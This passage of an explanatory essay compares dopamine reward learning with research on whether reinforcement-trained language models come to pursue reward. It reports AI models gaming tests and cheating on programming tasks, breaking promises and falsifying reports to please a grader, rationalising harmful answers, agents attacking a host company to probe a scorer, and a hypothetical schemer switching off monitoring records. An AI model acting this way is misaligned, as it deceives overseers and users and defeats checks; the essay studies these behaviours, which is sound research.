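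Repetition might still affect goals indirectly. If it strengthens a man's habit of going to his usual café regardless of how good the lunches are, he will be less likely to try the better café across the road, and his learned values will stay further from what his drives would favour.

Other dopamine signals seem to help animals learn facts. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used a task called sensory preconditioning. In this task, a rat first learns that one neutral cue follows another, such as a click after a tone. The rat then learns that the click predicts food, and the experimenter tests whether it also expects food after the tone. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum reflected errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward.

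A single error number could not identify which cue had been surprising. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* reports that the firing pattern across a small group of dopamine neurons in rats did identify the mispredicted event, and that scans of the human midbrain contained similar information. So dopamine may help to train the world-model too. Evolution built that system, but what an animal learns through it depends on which events occur together in its surroundings. A rat that has learned about tones and clicks has no new goal until one of them leads to something it wants.

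### Learning backwards from a reward

A more basic disagreement is whether dopamine teaches values at all. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to find what came before it. In their model, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), an animal learns how often a cue came before a reward, rather than how much reward to expect after the cue, as in the standard temporal-difference account.

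The chance that a reward follows a cue can be very different from the chance that the cue came before a given reward. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar arrives 10 times, always just after a tone. Sugar follows only 10% of the tones, but a tone comes before 100% of the sugar. An animal that looked back from the sugar to what came before it would quickly learn that the tone matters, but would need some further calculation to learn that the tone usually leads to nothing.

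The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* defends the standard account. Its author's laboratory put mice in a virtual corridor and suddenly moved them closer to or further from a reward. Dopamine briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back, as it should if it tracks changes in expected reward. The essay argues that ANCCR doesn't reproduce this pattern, although Jeong and colleagues say it does. The model also doesn't easily explain why dopamine dips further when an omitted reward was 90% likely than when it was 10% likely.

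The essay defends an account that its author's own laboratory has tested, but its objections are specific enough for others to check. It also acknowledges that no model explains all the data, and that Jeong and colleagues tested ANCCR against only fairly simple versions of the standard model. For now, the standard account seems to explain more of the evidence, though the work on neutral cues suggests that dopamine does more than either simple account allows.

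If ANCCR is right, innate circuits would still help start the learning. Under ANCCR, an animal learns mainly when it meets an event it already knows to be significant, so a newborn needs some such events before it has learned anything. Food and pain are obvious candidates. Later goals would again share an origin in the drives but differ in content, because the animal would learn what leads to food where it lives.

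More importantly, if the learner mainly stored causes, that would weaken the argument that each experience moves a learned value closer to the reward. More experience would make its knowledge of causes more accurate, but would not by itself bring its goals closer to the reward.

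## Whether AI systems trained with reinforcement come to pursue reward

Engineers choose an AI system's reward, and they can copy the system, change one thing about the copy's training and see whether the two then behave differently. Nobody can raise two copies of the same person with different rewards and compare what they end up wanting. In 2025 and 2026 several teams used this control over AI training to study whether language models trained by reinforcement come to pursue the reward itself.

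### How far an AI resembles a cortex

Reward signals change the connections in both brains and AI systems trained with reinforcement, and either may acquire goals that nobody specified. Musk's picture of AI as a third layer of the brain relies on this resemblance. But brains and these AI systems differ in ways that could affect which goals they acquire.

A language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing before it receives any reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) assume that developers will build very capable AI by training it first on prediction and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers determine its reward. The cortex also learns by predicting, but a baby feels hunger and warmth from the start, whereas a language model's reward comes later and,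 as Turner has acknowledged, may strengthen ideas the model already has.

Most models also have no lifelong source of reward. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training ends before people use the system. If a released model still pursues reward, it must be pursuing something it represents internally, such as the approval of the person or program that scores its answers.

Many models never have a critic either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, for example, used a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

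Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ takes the place of the reward in the policy-gradient update. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two good answers get +1 and the two bad ones get −1. The model doesn't have to store an estimate of how good its situation is. Developers who do train a critic usually leave it out of the system that people use. A system without a critic has no obvious counterpart to Byrnes's Thought Assessors, which score a person's thoughts throughout life.

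An AI's reward also differs from the brain's in where it comes from. Innate circuits reward sugar regardless of a person's plans, whereas somebody who judges an AI's answers draws on goals she has learned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can cause serious problems. In its example, a woman called Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream only because she wants to be healthy. An AI that learns from her choices may wrongly conclude that she enjoys vegetables.

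They then analyse a small artificial world in which an unpleasant stage leads to a valuable one. Suppose the unpleasant stage is worth −1 unit, the valuable one is worth 20, and a full round through both takes 100 steps on average. Going round repeatedly yields 0.19 units per step, while staying at the unpleasant stage yields −1. But people are always keen to reach the unpleasant stage, so an AI's reward function might mistakenly assign +1 to that stage. Under that function, staying there yields 1 unit per step and going round yields only 0.21. An AI that maximises its reward will then stay at the unpleasant stage, which is the worst option available.

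### A coin, a wall and a score

The AI in that example pursues what its reward function favours, and the reward function is wrong. Even with a correct reward function, training might produce a system that pursues what its designers intended, something that merely accompanied the reward, or the reward or score itself.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, seems to have learned roughly what its designers intended. Ngo and colleagues report that its developers trained it to follow instructions in English and that it then followed them in French too. It had apparently learned something about obedience that didn't depend on the language.

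The standard example of a system that pursues the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published this result in 2022, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Langosco and colleagues also reported a similar result from a game in which agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key always made sense. When the researchers later made keys more plentiful than boxes, the agents went on collecting keys they couldn't use. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skill carries over to a new situation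 but serves the wrong goal.

Reward may do little to correct such a goal. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 levels, each with one coin worth 10 points. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, looking for coins and running right both earn 10,000 points. If the designers put the coin somewhere else in 20 levels, an agent that runs right and misses those coins still earns 9,800.

Moving the coin would expose an agent that only runs right. It would not separate an agent that wants coins from one that wants points:

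| What the agent pursues | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere | Coin elsewhere, points for touching the left wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| The right-hand end | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Points | Goes right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the left wall, if it knows the rule |

Researchers can tell the first agent from the last only if the task and the score conflict and the agent knows they do. The small agents in these games probably had no concept of a score, so nobody could have run this test on them, but a language model does have that concept.

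Ngo and colleagues expect a trained system to favour the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. If supervisors often reward answers because of false beliefs, a system could learn to be convincing instead of truthful. If many tasks require money, it could learn to pursue money. But the process that delivers reward correlates with reward in every task. Ngo and colleagues call goals about this process feedback-mechanism-related goals, and one of their examples is maximising the number that a human supervisor records. A system might acquire this goal if reward repeatedly strengthened its reasoning about how to influence the supervisor. This could happen even if the supervisor's judgements were perfect, because altering the record would bring a high score under any reward function.

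This argument has a gap, since a system that never alters the record in training never gets a reward for doing so. Ngo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt Herd's expectation that better planning always brings a learner closer to its reward. A planner needs one model of how the world works and another of which outcomes bring reward. If the first improves but an error remains in the second, the planner will pursue the wrong goal more competently.

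### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, have proposed a behavioural selection model of how AI systems get their motives. They use "cognitive pattern" for anything inside an AI that drives some of its actions. Training preserves some of these patterns and removes others, so they ask which patterns would act in ways that lead training to preserve them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the model's authors, describes three kinds:

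- Fitness-seekers want influence after training for its own sake, or want something that leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want influence after training because it would help them achieve some other long-term goal.
- Kludges want a mixture of things that went along with success in training, such as pleasing users or passing tests.

If kludges, reward-seekers and schemers all adapt perfectly to their training, they will behave the same way during it, including by exploiting faulty tests, but they could behave very differently afterwards. Suppose a company puts an AI that cheated on programming tests in charge of its accounts. A kludge that liked passing tests might do ordinary work, because the job has no tests to pass. A capable reward-seeker might look for an unusual way to make its results look good, and a schemer might switch off the records that let people monitor it. Honest accounts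 in the first month would not show which kind of AI the company had.

The essay compares these differences with differences among people. Some people care more than others about status, risk, casual sex or having children, and so live differently, although natural selection favoured all these motives in at least some of their ancestors. But selection among an AI's cognitive patterns happens while a single system learns, so it is more like reward during a person's lifetime than like evolution.

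In the same essay, the author concedes that the model leaves out a great deal, including how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them, which could turn out to be the dominant cause. Like Millidge, the author also attributes much of human motivation to cultural evolution, and expects culture to shape AI systems too once they can remember more and communicate with each other reliably. Selection by reward would then explain only part of what these systems want.

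### Cheating as evidence of motive

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in June 2026 that cheating could make a model's abilities hard to measure. It was trying to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and the estimate depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

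| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The cheating doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing either. A student who copies a friend's homework may want a high mark, but he may also just want to go to bed, or think the teacher allows it.

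OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This interest is closer to reward-seeking than an ordinary shortcut is, but it doesn't show whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake.

Models trained to cheat openly also misbehave more on unfamiliar prompts, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Part of the evidence it cites is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study led by Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues argue that the models misbehave more because they come to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task.

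They add that developers can reduce the effect by using training instructions that ask for the bad behaviour, though this doesn't always work. The instructions make the rewarded behaviour match what the developers appear to want. If a model learns different general lessons from the same act and the same reward depending on the instructions, reward alone can't determine what it learns.

### A model that learned to cheat from honest answers

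*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat from examples in which it hadn't cheated. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems, each with one wrong test case among its tests. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating it as a special case. When the researchers told the model to make sure its program passed, it cheated 28% of the time.

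The researchers then collected answers in which the model had written an honest program, and checked them with another model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these, including the reasoning before each answer, but replaced the original instruction with a more innocent prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When they trained it on its own honest answers without changing the prompt, it cheated less.

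The reasoning in the examples probably explains much of the difference. About half of the honest answers mentioned the test cases, and 32% included an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding a workaround for the incorrect test but wrote a correct program. Similarly, if a boy spent ten minutes working out how to steal a bicycle, decided against it, and got a reward that strengthened everything he had just thought, he might become more likely to consider theft and might occasionally go through with it.

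Turner had suggested that perfect labels might not prevent this sort of problem, and he saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. A commenter replied that the experiment shows only that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common, since a network could learn to produce the same words through a different internal process. The researchers trained the model to imitate selected answers instead of rewarding it as it went along, so the experiment tested reinforcement only indirectly.

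The effect also depended on how much a model already cheated. The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheat less. In every model, training with the changed prompt led to more cheating than training with the original one. The researchers tested only one kind of programming task, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Their results still show that someone could judge every outcome correctly and strengthen a tendency they didn't want.

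### Values that meet a later reward

Byrnes imagined a campaigner for disarmament who protects his goal by refusing a drug that would change it. A language model usually can't refuse training that would change its goals, because its developers decide which tasks it gets. Khursheed and colleagues studied how well a model's earlier values survive such training. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow a constitution with rules such as being honest, avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for breaking one of the rules.

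One version of this training rewarded cheating on programming tasks. It raised the original model's rate of cheating on one set of new tasks from 3% to 38%, and models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat. Another version rewarded harmful answers, but only to requests with a particular stylistic feature. After 60 steps of training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models that had learned the constitution had reached 60% by then, and roughly matched the original model by step 120.

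Even the delay wasn't clearly due to the value that the reward opposed, because a model whose constitution had no rule against harm was slowed about as much. The reasons for the rules also made little difference. Reward overcame the rules both in models that had learned them without reasons and in models that had learned that the rules served American interests.

The earlier training still had some effect. Models with a constitution cheated less than the original model on short written tasks, which were unlike the programming tasks in their later training. When they gave harmful answers, they were also more likely to argue in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply (92% of cases, compared with 34% for the original model). The paper's title comes from an example in which the model reasoned that the weapon was only a small one. The rule had lost most of its effect on what the model did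 but still affected how it reasoned.

People make similar excuses. A man who has promised to stop drinking may decide that beer doesn't count. His excuse suggests that he still cares about the promise, or about how he sees himself. The model's excuse may only be wording that earlier training made common. These results also don't show that the model wanted reward, since it could have learned to answer certain requests without ever thinking about what would earn a high score.

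### A test that sets the grader against everyone else

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, designed a more direct test. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so they changed that belief and checked whether its behaviour changed.

The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what the grader wanted. The documents never described an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no example to copy. If the researchers had put the preferences in the prompt, a capable model might have recognised this as a test.

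In early trials, models drew conclusions about one party from documents about another. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. To rule this out, the researchers taught each model that the grader and some other party wanted opposite things, and taught a second copy the reverse. They then calculated

gap = R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

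where f is some behaviour and R is how often the model shows it. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

In one test, a model could complete a programming task only by using a restricted tool, and it could get access to the tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The researchers tested two copies of OpenAI's o3 from an early stage of training and two from a late stage, all before any safety training. In each pair, one copy had learned that the grader wanted tasks completed at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

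| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task completed | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model behaved honestly when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, but mostly broke its promise when it believed that only OpenAI's leadership wanted it. Before reading any of the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, as we would expect if it assumed that graders reward finished work. A second task, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, showed the same pattern.

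The researchers also studied trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of o3's training and 14 kinds of programming task, the models increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less when those other parties conflicted with one another, so the models had not simply become more responsive to anything they read. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others.

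The method resembles the devaluation test in rats, except that Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed would earn approval instead of the value of a food. In both cases, behaviour that changes without further rewards must depend on something the learner represents. A habit of breaking promises would have continued after the model learned that the grader now valued honesty.

The evidence is limited because it comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified the right party. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four kinds of task. The researchers think its training hadn't fully taken effect.

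### Telling reward-seeking from a habit of cheating

A model can learn a specific trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without caring about scores in general. To see how often models that learn such tricks also care about scores, Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. In gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks this model had learned, so its sensitivity to the grader went beyond them. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Documents about OpenAI may have been less relevant to Kimi, which comes from a different company, but Redwood had also noticed that it reasoned less explicitly about reward.

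Models can also come to think more about the grader without cheating much. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how people scored or monitored them as training in general capabilities went on. According to a reply in the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay critical of this research, successful cheating in the training environments stayed very low over the same period.

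*From personas to intentions* argues that most research on the characters of AI systems describes how they usually behave and doesn't look for evidence that could separate one motive from another. Researchers can get some of that evidence by changing a model's beliefs about the grader, and more by intervening inside the network. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. This suggests that the model hadn't just learned a narrow trick, which shouldn't depend on such a representation.

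Researchers could also give a model the high score before it starts and see whether it still cheats. A model that cheats to get the score should have less reason to cheat once the score is certain, while one that cheats out of habit should carry on. This test adapts a safety proposal from Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which suggests satisfying unintended AI preferences that, like human hunger today, are relatively cheap to satisfy.

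None of this would show whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake. A schemer would also try to please the grader, because a high score could protect its other goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to convince a model that the grader no longer had any power over it and see whether it still tried to please the grader.

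A model might also look loyal to users only because it thinks loyalty will score well. In some of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues published, models chose what users wanted because they guessed that graders would reward this choice. Safety training raises a similar problem. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than the late stage from before its safety training. The later training may have removed some of the tendency to pursue reward, or only made it harder to see.

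### What this can tell us about brains

The AI experiments are good evidence that reward doesn't always become the learner's goal, since the CoinRun agent acquired a goal that was neither the coin nor the score. They are also good evidence that reward doesn't always shape a learner only from outside, since the late version of o3 changed its behaviour according to what it thought would earn approval. Anyone who claims that reward must become a person's goal, or that it can only shape people from outside, needs an argument from facts about the brain.

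The experiments also suggest that we can't predict a learner's goals from its reward alone. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both learned to cheat for reward, but only one became much more sensitive to the grader. The same set of honest answers made some models cheat more and others less. A person comes to each new reward with innate wiring, a language and things she already cares about. These very likely affect the goals she learns, though experiments on language models can't measure how much.

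We also can't infer from them how often people pursue reward. The late version of o3 had been trained extensively on tasks with explicit scores, after training on text about graders. A toddler gets no explicit score for eating a banana and knows nothing about the hypothalamus. She might still come to want the pleasure of eating, but that would be a different goal from wanting the approval of whoever trained her.

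In this respect, a reward-seeking model is more like an employee than a brain with drives. Suppose a saleswoman promises a customer a refund, then learns that her manager counts only completed sales toward her bonus, and breaks the promise. She is responding to what her manager will reward, as o3 responded to its grader. But her bonus isn't the reward signal that trains her striatum. She may want the bonus to pay her children's school fees, and she may feel terrible about the customer. A test like the one on o3 would show that she works for the bonus, but not whether she wants whatever her hypothalamus and brainstem reward.

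A closer comparison would need an AI that learns throughout its life from a reward function its designers fixed in advance, and that has some choice over its experiences. Researchers could then see whether its goals moved towards the reward as it explored, or whether it learned to avoid experiences that would change those goals, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes.
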